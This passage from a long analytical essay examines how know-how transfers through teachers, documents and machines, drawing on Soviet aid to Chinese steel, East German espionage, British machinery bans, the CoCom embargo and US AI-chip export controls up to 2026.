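Giorcelli and Li describe how the effect of Soviet training could have lasted. Soviet experts taught Chinese plants a sampling method that cut the time to check the composition of molten iron from 50 minutes to two, so workers could correct a batch before it was finished. They also taught routine maintenance and encouraged plants to set up research laboratories. By the late 1960s the Soviet machines were obsolete. The trained plants were more likely than the machines-only plants to replace them with continuous casting, in which molten steel solidifies into usable shapes without first going into moulds. The machines-only plants were no more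 likely to do so than plants that had received nothing. After China opened to trade in 1978, the trained plants exported 33.9 percent more steel to the West than the machines-only plants did.

Training also seems to have spread. Plants that traded with trained plants produced about 20 percent more than those that traded with plants given only machines, perhaps because the trained plants ran courses for their suppliers and customers. Whole regions did not stay richer, though, according to work by Stephan Heblich and colleagues that Giorcelli and Li cite. Counties with one of the 156 Projects were well ahead of similar counties in the 1980s but had lost the advantage by 2010.

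### How far to trust the comparison

The comparison depends on the claim that accidents and delays, rather than officials, decided what Soviet help each plant got. The evidence for this is decent. Each plant copied a particular Soviet one, and the experts and interpreters had prepared for that plant, so officials couldn't easily send them to a plant they favoured instead. Before the help arrived, the three groups had similar output, workforces, access to coal and planned delivery dates. The results also hold without Manchuria, where Japan had built steelworks before 1945.

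But actual dates could differ from planned ones. A plant that received machines and no training before July 1960 probably received them late. It would have been installing them during the Great Leap Forward, Mao's disastrous attempt at rapid industrialisation, just before its only source of spare parts disappeared. Some of the apparent effect of missing training may therefore be due to bad timing. Giorcelli and Li find that the three groups' counties suffered similarly in the famine that followed, which eases this concern but doesn't show that late machines arrived complete.

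The timing also weakens one of their main checks, that the groups followed the same trend in the five years before the help came. Experts usually stayed for three years, and Giorcelli and Li say that where the break interrupted training, 32 to 35 of the planned 36 months were over. Most of the training must therefore have begun by 1957, though Baotou, where the experts arrived in 1958, is hard to fit into this timetable. In 1952, five years earlier, the two governments were signing the first agreements, and the average project wasn't due to start until 1955. Few of the trained plants can have had five full years of earlier output to compare.

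Some of the supporting figures also contradict each other. The 20 steel projects cost an average of $747 million each, or about $15 billion together, which is less than a fifth of the $80 billion total. Yet Giorcelli and Li put steel's share at 45 percent. They also give average profits of 114 million yuan a year for the 304 steel plants. If that is the figure for each plant, the plants together earned about 35 billion yuan a year, or about $138 billion at the paper's conversion rate. But Giorcelli and Li put value added, which includes profit, at only $15.7 billion a year for all 139 projects.

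The 114 million yuan may be the profit of a whole cluster of about 15 plants. That would remove most of the contradiction, but it would undermine Giorcelli and Li's claim that a plant could have paid for new technology out of about six years' retained profits. With a fifteenth of the money, it would have needed about 90 years. Neither problem directly affects the estimates of steel output, and both may be slips, but they are good reasons to check the rest.

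Even if every estimate is correct, the study doesn't fully separate the effect of people from the effect of documents. The Soviet experts taught, but they also shared designs and technical data, and they took their materials away when they left. A machines-only plant therefore lost documents as well as teachers. The results would show that machines aren't enough, but not whether good manuals could have made up the difference.

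### The retracted Italian study

Until December 2026 a second study seemed to confirm the Chinese pattern. In *The Long-Term Effects of Management and Technology Transfers*, Giorcelli (2019) examined a 1950s American programme that took Italian managers to visit US firms and supplied Italian companies with advanced machines. Firms that sent managers improved for at least 15 years. Firms that received machines improved too, but their gains levelled off, and the two kinds of help worked better together. As Ansell (2026) explains in *Performing the Social Sciences*, an unexpected budget cut had supposedly limited the programme to five provinces, so firms that had applied from other provinces could serve as the comparison group.

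In a comment with the same title as the study, the economist Davide Cantoni (2026) reports that he checked the archives and found no evidence of a five-province limit or of 1,275 managers making the trip. He couldn't locate the records of the participating firms, and he thinks about 360 people went. One of the five provinces, Monza, became a province only in 2004, according to Il Post's *C'è un grosso caso di frode nel mondo accademico* (2026).

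The *American Economic Review*, which had published the study, began investigating it in early 2025, according to Retraction Watch's *Journal's investigation into paper finds modern text in images* (2026). Giorcelli sent the journal ten images of documents she dated to the 1950s. A font specialist the journal hired concluded that nine contained text from the digital era and that someone had probably replaced text in the tenth. The journal retracted the study on 1 December, and Giorcelli contests the decision, according to the Daily Bruin's *Economics journal retracts UCLA professor's article, citing evidence authenticity issues* (2026).

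The Italian study should no longer count as evidence about what carries know-how. It is less clear what the retraction means for the Chinese study, which has a second author, Bo Li of Peking University, and public data and code. But Il Post reports that other economists have since raised doubts online about more of Giorcelli's work. The two papers are also very alike. In each, an outside shock divides similar firms into groups, and the benefit of machines fades while the benefit of training lasts. The Italian result can no longer be used to confirm the Chinese one.

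Until outsiders have checked the Chinese plant records against the archives, it seems better to treat the 20 and 50 percent figures as a plausible hypothesis than as a measurement. The same goes for the 15 percent gain in Chinese steel that Markevich and Santavirta compare with their Karelian result. The 15 percent figure probably comes from an earlier draft of this research.

Evidence beyond Giorcelli's work supports the weaker claim that machines deliver less than expected without training. The Karelian mills kept their gains after most of the Finns had left, which is hard to explain by tools alone. American companies' own foreign factories were also slow to start, even though they had all the right equipment.

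### What East Germany got from stolen papers

East Germany is a test of how well papers carry know-how when there are hardly any people to teach it. Its security service, the Stasi, ran informants in West German companies and research institutes. In *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, Glitz and Meyersson (2020) linked the information these informants supplied between 1970 and 1989 to the productivity gap between the two countries, industry by industry. They conclude that without the spying, East Germany's productivity relative to West Germany's would have been 13.3 percent lower at the end of the Cold War.

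The 13.3 percent is a share of East Germany's productivity, which was low. West German productivity was 3.6 times as high by then, according to ITIF (2020), a Washington think tank that summarised an earlier draft. Without the spying, it would have been about 4.2 times as high. Two decades of successful theft helped East German industry noticeably but still left it very far behind.

The 2017 draft gave a different estimate, a loss of 10.3 percent, and a much larger effect in electronics, where espionage raised productivity by 41 percent. ITIF also repeats the draft's figure that a spying programme costing €11 million created €5.8 billion, a return of more than 500 to 1. That figure presumably leaves out what East German factories spent on turning the documents into products, which is usually most of the cost of using someone else's documents.

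Two other findings from Glitz and Meyersson matter more for export controls. A relatively small number of high-quality items produced most of the gain, and the gain was larger in industries where East Germany was already close to West Germany's technological frontier.

Both findings make sense if a stolen document helps by filling a gap in a factory's knowledge. Suppose making a product takes 100 steps, and a stolen report explains five of them. A factory that has mastered the other 95 can start production. A factory that has mastered only 40 still has 55 to work out, and its engineers may not even understand the report. This also suggests why most stolen documents are of little use. They contain information the thief already has or can't yet use.

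The Stasi may have targeted industries that planners were already giving extra money, which would make the spying look more productive than it was. Productivity is also hard to measure in an economy where officials set the prices, although *The benefits of industrial espionage*, a summary from the Barcelona School of Economics, reports similar results with plain output per worker. And informants can explain things as well as copy them, so the papers may have come with some teaching.

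East Germany was also unusually well prepared to use the documents. Its engineers spoke the same language as the people who wrote them, and many of its factories had belonged to the same companies before 1945. A country with equally good engineers but a different industrial tradition would probably have learned less from the same files.

### Germany's own papers after 1945

After the Second World War, the victors could take papers from Germany openly. Britain and the United States sent teams of investigators, often people from the same industry at home, into German factories and laboratories. The investigators questioned staff, photographed documents and wrote thousands of reports, and the US Commerce Department sold copies cheaply to any company that wanted them.

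Historians disagree about the value of the German know-how the Allies took after the Second World War. In 1947 the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, accused the Western powers of taking $10 billion in German patents and know-how. John Gimbel, who wrote the standard history of the American programme, thought that figure wasn't far off. Douglas O'Reagan, in *Taking Nazi Technology* (2019), puts more weight on the complaint that reports often lacked what a company needed to make the product on its own. Many companies wanted to talk to the Germans who had done the work. Gimbel's figure is closer to a price for what the Allies took, which can differ widely from how much of it they could use, the question O'Reagan is asking.

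American engineers needed hardly any teaching to build tape recorders like Germany's. In 1945 Jack Mullin, an engineer in the US Army Signal Corps, sent home two German Magnetophon recorders and 50 reels of tape. Ampex, a small Californian company that made electric motors, shipped its own professional recorder in 1948. American engineers already understood amplifiers, motors and magnetic recording. They had lacked a good example of coated tape and the circuit that made it sound clear, and they could examine both on a workbench.

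With rockets, by contrast, neither the United States nor the Soviet Union had built anything like the German V-2 missile, and neither thought that papers and hardware would be enough. The United States captured tons of documents on the V-2 and enough parts to assemble dozens, but it also brought over Wernher von Braun and more than 100 of his colleagues. In October 1946 the Soviet Union moved more than 2,000 German specialists east, including rocket and aircraft engineers, mostly without asking them.

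### The Rolls-Royce Nene

In 1946 the British government, which wanted trade with Moscow, let Rolls-Royce sell Nene and Derwent jet engines to the Soviet Union. The Soviets received about 55 engines but no licence to manufacture them. The Nene was among the most powerful jet engines in the world, with more than twice the thrust of the German wartime designs that Soviet factories were then copying.

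Engineers under Vladimir Klimov took the engines apart, measured them and put a copy of the Nene into production as the RD-45. They later developed it into the more powerful VK-1. The RD-45 powered the MiG-15 fighter, which American pilots faced over Korea in November 1950, about four years after Britain approved the sale.

The Nene was much easier to copy than the dense chips that the National Academies panel discussed. It had large metal parts whose shapes an engineer could measure, and a simple, sturdy type of compressor. But engineers could not get all the know-how by measuring parts. The turbine blades were made of an alloy that had to survive extreme heat, so Soviet metallurgists had to analyse it and devise an equivalent.

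They could do that because the Soviet Union already had a large aero-engine industry. Its designers had worked on their own jets and could learn from captured German engines and engineers. Klimov had made his name in the 1930s by adapting a French Hispano-Suiza aircraft engine that the Soviet Union had licensed. So the Soviet Union did have foreign teachers, but a decade earlier and for a different engine.

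In 1956, ten years after the sale, the engine reached China, where a factory at Shenyang, in the north-east, began making a version of the VK-1 with Soviet drawings and advisers. China had repaired aircraft engines but had no experience of mass-producing jets, and nobody expected it to copy the engine just by measuring a sample.

### When a recipient can do without teachers

These cases support the rule that a recipient can do without teachers if it already makes something that needs most of the same skills, and if the papers or the sample contain what it lacks. Soviet engine makers in 1947 met both conditions, as did American electronics firms with the tape recorder and the stronger East German industries with West German documents. Karelian loggers and the builders of the first Soviet car plants did not meet both, and neither did Chinese steelmakers in the 1950s, even if the exact figures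 are uncertain.

This rule becomes true by definition if a recipient is called capable whenever its copying succeeds, so it is useful only if officials judge capability beforehand. They could look at what the country already makes in the same family of products, at what quality, and whether the people who run those production lines could describe the missing step. That is harder than counting patents or graduates, but officials could do it before a licence decision.

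The rule is also about reproducing a known design, which is different from keeping up with new ones, as the Soviet copies of IBM computers showed. Klimov's engineers did better with the Nene because they then improved it.

Even under this rule, teachers can help a capable recipient. In Karelia the most literate districts gained the most from them. Pratt & Whitney, the American engine maker, could presumably have copied the Nene at least as well as Klimov did, but it took out a licence and built the engine with Rolls-Royce's cooperation. A licence was the legal route, and quicker than rediscovering what Rolls-Royce already knew.

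Teachers are valuable mostly because they save time, and how much they save depends on how much know-how the recipient lacks. Suppose a recipient has to take the steps in order, and needs three months to work out each missing step alone but one month with a teacher. If it lacks four steps, withholding teachers delays it by 8 months. If it lacks 40, the delay is 80 months, or nearly seven years. Real cases would be messier, since some steps may be impossible to find alone and others may be unnecessary. But the same ban on technical assistance can delay one country by years and another by months.

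The Bucy panel ranked teaching above documents. That ranking is about right for a buyer that is far behind, which is how many American executives saw the Soviet Union in 1976. As a rival gets closer, teaching should lose some of its lead over documents. Know-how then becomes harder for the government to control, because long contracts with foreign firms, the channel it can control best, matter less, and copied files, the channel it controls worst, matter more.

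Glitz and Meyersson's result suggests that a supplier needn't guard every file equally. If a few items produced most of East Germany's gain, a supplier would do better to protect the handful of documents a strong rival needs to complete its process than to classify everything. But the supplier has to know what the rival is missing, and a company usually knows its own secrets much better than its competitor's gaps. AI model weights would be near the top of the list of files to protect, because they work as soon as someone runs them.

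A country can also be close to the frontier in one industry and far behind in another. Soviet engineers could copy a jet engine while they were still bringing in Germans to teach them about rockets, and East Germany was much closer to the West in some industries than in others. A control list that assigns a whole country one level of danger will therefore stop some documents that its engineers can't use and let through some that they can. It would make more sense to set the rules industry by industry and revise them as the recipient learns.

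## Did past controls delay rivals? Industrial Britain and the Cold War embargo

Britain tried for more than a century to keep its industrial know-how at home, and the United States and its allies spent 45 years trying to keep strategic technology from the Soviet Union. In both cases the rivals got much of what they wanted. It is harder to establish how much the controls delayed them, since they had other reasons to be behind.

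### What Britain banned

David Jeremy's *British Textile Technology Transmission to the United States* (1973) counts ten major laws between 1695 and 1799 restricting the emigration of skilled workers and the export of machinery. A law of 1718 made it a crime to entice skilled workers abroad, and a worker who ignored an official warning to come home could lose his property. In 1749 Parliament extended the offence to cover enticing workers in any British manufacture. Further laws, mostly from 1774 to 1782, banned exports of textile tools and machines. Legislators evidently thought losing workers was worse than losing equipment. In Ireland, luring a textile worker abroad could bring a £500 fine and a year in prison, while exporting textile tools brought a £200 fine and the loss of the goods.

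Jeremy's *Damming the Flood* (1977) draws on the records of the Board of Trade, which coordinated much of the enforcement. It finds that the policy became more contradictory and harder to enforce over time, despite the officials' ingenuity. Officials had trouble even stopping people at the docks. Samuel Mearbeck, a cutler who reached Boston with his tools, wrote home in 1817 that American customs officers had asked how he got out of England without swearing a false oath. He made them laugh by answering with a line of satirical verse that blamed such oaths on the people who impose them.

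### Samuel Slater and the missing mechanic

Samuel Slater, the best-known emigrant, had risen to superintendent in an English cotton mill that used Richard Arkwright's spinning machines. According to American Heritage, he memorised the smallest details of the equipment and boarded a ship in September 1789, listed as a farm labourer. Jeremy reports that Slater decided to emigrate after reading in a newspaper that Pennsylvania had paid a man named John Hague £100 and was supporting a society to promote manufacturing.

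Slater went to Rhode Island, where the merchant Moses Brown had bought spinning machines in 1788 and 1789. According to the historian Gail Fowler Mohanty, artisans had to refine those machines to make them spin yarn well. Slater hired machinists from a local workshop, and the mill was running by the end of 1790, according to PBS. Rhode Island already had machines, money and capable metalworkers, and Slater supplied the experience of running a whole mill.

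In Philadelphia, too, machines were of little use without someone who understood them. Joseph Hague left Liverpool in May 1774, and by the following March he had built Philadelphia's first known spinning jenny, a fairly simple hand-worked machine. When a spinning mule, a newer and more complicated machine, arrived from England in 1783, Hague failed to assemble it. In 1790 William Pollard applied for an American patent on a version of Arkwright's water frame, but it seems to have had two pairs of rollers instead of Arkwright's four, which would have limited how finely it could draw out the cotton.

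Patent and arrival dates give a rough idea of the delay. The jenny reached America less than five years after its English patent of 1770, while Arkwright's frame, patented in 1769, took 21 years to reach a successful American mill. The British laws were much the same for both machines, so they can't explain the difference. Arkwright's frame was harder to build and needed a whole mill around it, and the War of Independence intervened. Private secrecy mattered too. English mill owners built high walls and gatehouses and turned strangers away, and Jeremy, in *The Invention and Diffusion of New Technology in the Global Cotton Industry*, calls secretiveness the greatest barrier to the spread of cotton technology. The bans may account for some of the 21 years, but nobody has been able to say how many.

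### From artisans to drawings and tools

Jeremy found that between 1790 and 1830 cotton technology spread between Britain, France and the United States largely through migrant artisans. French manufacturers sent agents to English towns to offer workers high wages. Employers then kept the workers in France with contracts, debts and a passport system. Some employers sent workers back to England to fetch the latest machines and recruit others.

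A country needed a knowledgeable mechanic most when it was adopting a new system. Once the system was running, it could learn later improvements from drawings or sample machines. By the 1820s Britain's own experts disagreed about how far France had got. The London engineer Henry Maudslay told a parliamentary committee that the French needed only drawings from encyclopaedias. Manchester manufacturers answered that a copyist needed a full-size machine, not just a model. Jeremy suspects that Maudslay, who had pioneered precision metal-cutting tools, overrated foreigners who didn't yet have them.

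Parliament let artisans emigrate freely from 1824 but kept the ban on exporting many machines. This made some sense if machines and drawings were replacing artisans as the way know-how spread, but officials chose the wrong machines to control. William Huskisson, who ran the Board of Trade, allowed exports of bulky machinery that used a lot of raw material and tried to hold back light, ingenious machines. In a February 1841 debate (Hansard, *Exportation of Machinery*), the Belfast MP Emerson Tennent said that in practice officials passed any machine driven by a screw an inch and a half thick.

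Officials also allowed "tools" to be exported freely, although by then the word covered lathes, drills and planing machines up to 30 feet long. Manchester's MP, Mark Philips, said that Britain was exporting as many each year as eight or ten of its largest machine-making works would need. Tennent compared the policy to giving foreigners the tree and refusing them the fruit. These were the keystone machines of their day, and they did work that had once required a long apprenticeship, so exporting them also sent some of the artisan's skill abroad.

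*Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, a blogger's reading of Jeremy's research, describes the same shift of know-how from individual artisans to small specialised teams and then to machine tools. The blogger thinks the British rules didn't keep up. By 1841 Tennent had seen a machine works in Hamburg whose director, workmen, tools, models and even coal were English.

### The price of a smuggled cotton mill

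Manufacturers who wanted a banned machine could insure against its discovery. The mathematician Charles Babbage reported in 1832, in *On the Effect of Taxes and of Legal Restrictions upon Manufactures*, that insurers charged 30 to 40 percent of the machinery's value, and less for larger loads. In 1841 the machine-makers' association put the premium at 40 to 50 percent for bulky machines, 10 to 25 percent for small ones, and an average of 25 percent for all the machinery of a cotton mill.

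An insurer who charges a 25 percent premium and pays the full value of every seized machine will lose money if customs officers seize more than a quarter of the machines. The actual seizure rate must have been lower, because the premium also had to cover the smugglers' costs and profit. The machine-makers wanted Parliament to repeal the ban, so they had a motive to make smuggling look easy, but Babbage's figure suggests they didn't exaggerate much.

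Smugglers often gave the goods a false name. One exporter shipped 500 "spiral cutters", blades for trimming woollen cloth, as "chaff cutters", which are farm tools. An applicant who was refused a licence told the Board of Trade that his machine would leave the country within 24 hours anyway. Customs officers admitted in the 1820s that they could hardly tell banned machines from permitted ones, according to Hansard. French customs readily admitted a machine if the importer swore that it had been smuggled, and apparently waived the 35 percent duty they charged on legal imports. If so, the duty the French buyer saved roughly covered the smuggler's charge.

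The ban still raised costs. Tennent described a linen mill at Ghent that had cost £8 per spindle, 60 to 78 percent more than the £4 10s to £5 a better one would have cost in Belfast, though some of the difference came from more expensive iron, coal and labour. He feared that repeal would give the Belgians better machines for less money. But he also thought that the ban, more than anything else, had driven continental firms to build their own machines. By 1841 they could make many parts more cheaply than they could buy smuggled English ones.

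Parliament's committee recommended repeal that June, according to The Spectator, and the ban ended in 1843. For its last two decades, it had mostly raised the price foreign buyers paid, and the extra money went to smugglers. The ban may have worked better in the 1780s, when a mill still needed a skilled worker like Slater, but the government then had little power to stop anyone willing to lie about his trade from emigrating.

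### How CoCom worked

The Cold War embargo started with much stronger enforcement than Britain's earlier controls. CoCom's members included the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan, and numbered 17 governments by the end. They met regularly in Paris to agree on lists of goods that none would sell to the Soviet bloc without the others' consent. The three lists covered weapons, nuclear equipment and dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Most arguments were about dual-use goods such as computers, telephone exchanges and machine tools.

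A CoCom member that wanted to sell a listed item could request an exception by showing that the item no longer mattered militarily or was unlikely to end up in military use. The decision had to be unanimous, so a single government could veto the sale. For the least sensitive items, members could approve sales themselves and tell the others afterwards. A parallel committee, ChinCom, applied a stricter embargo to China in the 1950s.

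CoCom was not based on a treaty and had no penalties of its own. Each government wrote its own export law, ran its own customs service and decided how hard to look for violations. Galeev and Sastry write in *The Cold War History of Export Controls* that only the United States controlled what happened to goods after they reached their first foreign buyer.

The vetoes stopped fewer sales than one might expect. Critics of broad controls often point out that détente brought thousands of requests for exceptions a year. The United States itself denied fewer than 5 percent of the applications American companies filed in 1978 for exports to the Soviet Union, according to the Hoover Institution. The low denial rate doesn't prove the controls were weak, because companies rarely apply for a licence they expect the government to refuse.

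### The Bryant grinders

Bryant Chucking Grinder, a Vermont company, made machines that ground the tiny ball bearings used in missile guidance. The Kennedy administration blocked a Soviet order for 45 of them in 1961. In 1972, during détente, the Nixon administration approved the sale of 164. By then, firms in other countries made comparable machines.

The refusal kept this model of grinder from the Soviet Union for 11 years. *Hard Then, Harder Now* says the sale likely helped the Soviet Union improve the guidance of its ballistic missiles. But Soviet engineers were flight-testing their new, more accurate missiles by 1973, so they must have designed the guidance systems before the American grinders could have made much difference. The grinders probably helped more with making good bearings in quantity, which is also why the National Academies panel treated such machines as keystone equipment.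 Nobody outside the Soviet Union knew how many of its bearings were made on these grinders.

### The Kama truck plant

The Kama River plant, about 900 kilometres east of Moscow, was one of the largest truck factories in the world. The Soviet government first asked Ford, which had helped build the plant at Gorky, to help build it, but Ford declined in 1970 after the US defence secretary objected. Soviet officials then bought different parts of the plant from American, West German, French, Italian and Japanese firms. American companies designed the foundry and supplied furnaces and a computer, under licences that Washington began to approve in 1971. The first trucks came out in 1976.

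Western governments had treated the Kama truck plant as civilian, but some of the Soviet troops who invaded Afghanistan in December 1979 rode in its trucks, which outraged members of Congress. The Carter administration cut off further American equipment for the plant in 1980, four years after it began producing trucks. As the Bucy panel had warned, Washington could stop the supply of spare parts but could not take back the factory.

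Ford's refusal probably delayed the plant somewhat, since Soviet officials then had to coordinate dozens of suppliers themselves. A full Western refusal would have delayed it longer but wouldn't have kept the Soviet army out of Afghanistan, because the army already had other trucks, some of them from factories that Westerners had helped build 50 years earlier.

### The quiet propellers

In 1981 the Soviet Union arranged to buy large computer-controlled milling machines that could cut the complicated curves of a ship's propeller. The machines came from Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics company Toshiba, and their control systems from Kongsberg, a Norwegian state firm. The exporters shipped them directly to a shipyard in Leningrad. Japan's trade ministry registered the machines as older models that CoCom didn't control, and its Norwegian counterpart recorded the control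 systems as spare parts for a civilian factory, much as the cloth blades had left Britain as chaff cutters. The suppliers were still updating the software at Soviet sites in 1984.

The affair became public in 1987, after an employee of a Japanese trading company reported it to CoCom. Members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio outside the Capitol. In 1988 Congress banned imports from Toshiba Machine for three years, while the parent company lost only its US government contracts. Galeev and Sastry incorrectly describe this as a full ban on imports of Toshiba products. Japan prosecuted Toshiba Machine and tightened its own export rules.

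The Victor III class, which entered service in the late 1970s, was already much quieter than earlier Soviet submarines several years before the Toshiba machines arrived. These dates fit poorly with critics' claim that the sale made Soviet submarines so quiet that NATO could no longer track them. The Soviet navy also already had a reason to work on noise. Since the late 1960s, John Walker, an American naval officer, had been selling the KGB secrets that revealed how easily the US Navy could follow Soviet submarines.

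The propeller is also only one source of a submarine's noise. At low speed, much of the sound comes from pumps, turbines and gears, which the milling machines did not improve. The machines probably let the shipyard make better propellers, faster and more consistently, for the submarines of the mid-1980s. That would have extended a trend the Soviet navy had already started, and no public evidence separates the machines' effect from that of the existing trend.

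In *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today*, US Foreign Service officer Darrow Godeski Merton values the machines at $17 million and cites a $30 billion estimate of the damage. But he points out that the estimate rested mainly on a claim that the United States would have to replace its entire fleet of nuclear submarines, which it didn't do.

### The Farewell papers

The Farewell papers revealed how much of the Soviet effort bypassed the embargo. The KGB had set up Directorate T in 1963 to acquire Western equipment, and by the early 1980s the unit had about 1,000 agents on the task worldwide. Between 1976 and 1980 the programme met 3,500 requests from the ministries, about half of all those they made. Soviet and allied intelligence services met roughly two-thirds of the 3,500.

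Soviet officials calculated that the ministries building aircraft and armour, the two that gained most from the acquisitions, had saved research worth $800 million, or more than 100,000 years of scientists' work. That is equivalent to 20,000 extra researchers for five years, though the officials had reason to exaggerate. A 1985 Pentagon study tried to calculate what the acquisitions were worth to the Soviet Union and what they cost the West, but the National Academies panel rejected it as unconvincing.

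France, which had received the papers first, expelled 47 Soviet officials in 1983. The Pentagon published a summary of the papers in 1985 and used it to argue for tighter export controls. That was an odd response to a Soviet programme that relied so much on spies, although it makes more sense for the equipment that middlemen bought openly and smuggled out.

The papers also suggest that the embargo burdened the Soviet Union by keeping tens of thousands of people busy finding things that Western companies could simply order. According to Galeev and Sastry, Soviet ministries even bid against each other. At one point a truck plant, arms factories, the state tourism agency and the Soviet Olympic Committee were all trying to get the same IBM computer.

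### How long was the delay?

Several officials and scholars have tried to say how far behind the embargo kept the Soviet Union.

| Who | What they judged | Gap | Role of controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maurice Mountain, who ran the Pentagon's export controls, 1978 | Electronics | 2–5 years | They contributed to it |
| Pentagon, using the Farewell papers | Microelectronics | 10–12 years in the mid-1970s, 4–6 by the mid-1980s | Soviet acquisitions narrowed it |
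| CIA, 1986 | Chip industry | 8–9 years | "Possibly" a factor |
| National Academies panel, 1987 | Most dual-use technology | 5–10 years, not closing | Controls still needed, but easy to overrate |
| Philip Hanson, economist | Military capabilities | No figure | "Probably" an important constraint |

Most of these estimates measure how far behind the Soviet Union was, not how much of that gap the embargo caused. An eight-year gap could come from an embargo, badly run factories or a late start. Mountain's estimate is the only one that links the controls to a number of years, and he said only that they contributed to the lead. Even if they caused all of the lead he described, the delay was at most five years, and he had no reason to understate the effect of a programme he ran.

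The figures also cover different things, which may be why the Pentagon and the CIA reached such different conclusions at almost the same time. The best chip that a Soviet laboratory could make by hand might be four years behind, while the chips that its factories could make by the million were nine years behind. The Pentagon's figure is also hard to believe at face value. If the Soviet Union was 11 years behind in 1975 and five in 1985, it covered 16 years of American progress in ten, moving 1.6 times as fast as the American chip industry in one of that industry's best decades. The CIA's estimate for 1986, with the same starting point, implies about 1.25 times.

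The estimates came from people with different stakes in the answer. The Pentagon wanted tighter controls, and a shrinking lead supported its case. James Noren, a CIA economist, later wrote that the agency's economists were "consistently bearish" about export controls because Washington often failed to bring its allies along and Moscow usually found substitutes inside its own bloc. He also admitted that the agency struggled to measure the illegal trade. The US Office of Technology Assessment had concluded in 1979 that most observers thought Western technology had helped the Soviet military but disagreed on how much.

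Merton suggests that Moscow's hard lobbying against the embargo is the best indirect evidence that it hurt. The lobbying and the tens of thousands of collectors both show that the embargo was a nuisance. But the lobbying doesn't show a long delay, since any buyer will lobby against a rule that raises its costs. The estimates fit a delay in electronics of anywhere from a few months to about five years, and they give little reason to prefer one end of the range.

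### Was it the embargo or the planners?

The main alternative explanation is that Soviet planning would have kept the country nearly as far behind without an embargo. The Hoover Institution found that even the studies designed to measure the effect of export controls offered no substantial evidence that the effect was significant.

Production quotas made Soviet managers wary of new processes. Ministries also kept secrets from each other, so laboratories repeated each other's work and factories never heard of the results. The embargo didn't stop Xerox from selling the Soviet Union 4,000 photocopiers, but a survey years later, in 1975, found that 85 percent of design offices were still copying drawings by hand.

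The Soviet armed forces are stronger evidence that the embargo was not the main obstacle. CoCom aimed at military technology, yet Soviet weapons lagged less than Soviet consumer goods, and many of those in service were about as modern as Western ones. The military got the best scientists, the best equipment and the power to make factories innovate. Since priority made that much difference, the civilian economy's problem was largely internal. Easing the embargo didn't help much either. Washington relaxed its controls from 1969 and tightened them about ten years later, and the overall gap with the West didn't close in between.

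Planning can't be the whole explanation, because the same system learned much in the 1930s from foreigners who taught workers on the spot at the Karelian sawmills and at Gorky. CoCom and American licensing made such long contact much harder in electronics, so Soviet engineers had to work from smuggled machines and stolen papers, from which they could learn less. The embargo may therefore have caused some of what looks like a Soviet failure to absorb technology. The 1930s are an imperfect guide, though, because chips are much harder to make than sawn timber.

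Comparing countries cannot settle whether central planning or the embargo held back the Soviet economy, because every country in the Soviet bloc had both, including East Germany, which fell far behind West Germany. The best available test is Soviet industries that faced little embargo. One of these was chemicals, where the country kept importing plants for decades. This favours planning as the explanation for the economy as a whole, but the embargo may still have delayed electronics, where controls were tightest, by a few years.

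The two explanations also interact. Suppose an embargo keeps 50 of 100 useful foreign processes from a country. A country that puts 20 percent of what it gets to good use loses 10 working processes, but one that uses 90 percent loses 45. Bad planning would therefore have made the embargo look weaker than it would have been against a better-run economy. But an economy that can use 90 percent of its imports can probably also invent or copy many of the missing 50, as the continental machine-makers did by 1841. We can't learn from the Soviet record how quickly such an economy would do so.

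## Chips and chipmaking machines: does denial still work?

An AI chip is a finished product, although its buyer uses it to make AI models. A lithography machine, which prints circuit patterns onto silicon with light, is a means of production that a factory can use for years to make chips. The historical cases suggest that such machines are harder to replace than finished products. Soviet engineers copied the Nene jet engine within a few years because they already had suitable factories, but Soviet ministries waited 11 years for American ball-bearing grinders.

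By the end of that wait, firms in other countries were making comparable grinders, and several earlier bans on machines failed for the same reason. Lithography is different because only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, sells the most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. The Dutch government hasn't let it sell any to China. A factory with older machines can still print fine patterns by exposing each layer several times, but this takes longer and ruins more chips. Chinese engineers, some of whom used to work for ASML, are trying to build an EUV machine of their own.

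Huawei's history shows how much depends on the factory. In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, a 2025 interview, Chris McGuire, who worked on the controls in the Biden administration, says that in 2019 Huawei designed the most powerful AI chip in the world, at least on paper. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made it. After Washington cut Huawei off from TSMC, the company still had its designers but had to rely on a Chinese factory. It produced no AI chips until 2024, and by then it was well behind Nvidia.

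Chipmaking machines are also easier to guard than chips. ASML ships a few dozen EUV machines a year, and its own engineers have to install each one, whereas Nvidia made about five million AI chips in 2025.

### The rules from 2022 to mid-2026

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the first of the current rules on 7 October 2022, requiring exporters to get a licence before sending China advanced AI chips, many supercomputer parts, or equipment for making advanced chips. *A Seismic Shift*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, called this the most expansive export control action in decades. Until then, officials had followed what national security adviser Jake Sullivan called a "sliding scale", letting China buy older technology as American technology advanced. Sullivan now wanted the United States to keep "as large of a lead as possible".

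Nvidia responded with the H800, a slightly modified version of its H100 chip that stayed within the new limits. Chinese firms could buy it for nearly seven months, according to *The H20 Problem* from IFP, another Washington think tank. In October 2023 BIS simplified the performance test, which brought the H800 under the export controls (BIS 2023). It also began requiring licences for sales to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the chips were going. Nvidia then designed the H20, which had less processing power but fast memory.

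In December 2024 BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* restricted more chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip. By then Washington had discovered a much larger gap in its controls. Huawei had used shell companies to buy more than two million dies, the pieces of silicon inside finished chips, from TSMC. Huawei's best chip in 2025, the Ascend 910C, comes close to Nvidia's H100 on paper. Each 910C uses two dies, so these purchases may have supplied enough silicon for a million of them.

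BIS responded in January 2025 with the foundry due diligence rule, which requires foundries, companies that make chips to others' designs, to presume that an advanced chip is a restricted AI chip unless they can show otherwise. The same month, the outgoing administration published a worldwide licensing system in BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the system, and in January 2026 it relaxed the rules for the H200.

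On 31 May 2026, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) reminded exporters that exports to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries also need licences. That requirement was already two and a half years old, so the reminder suggests that some sellers had overlooked it or pretended to.

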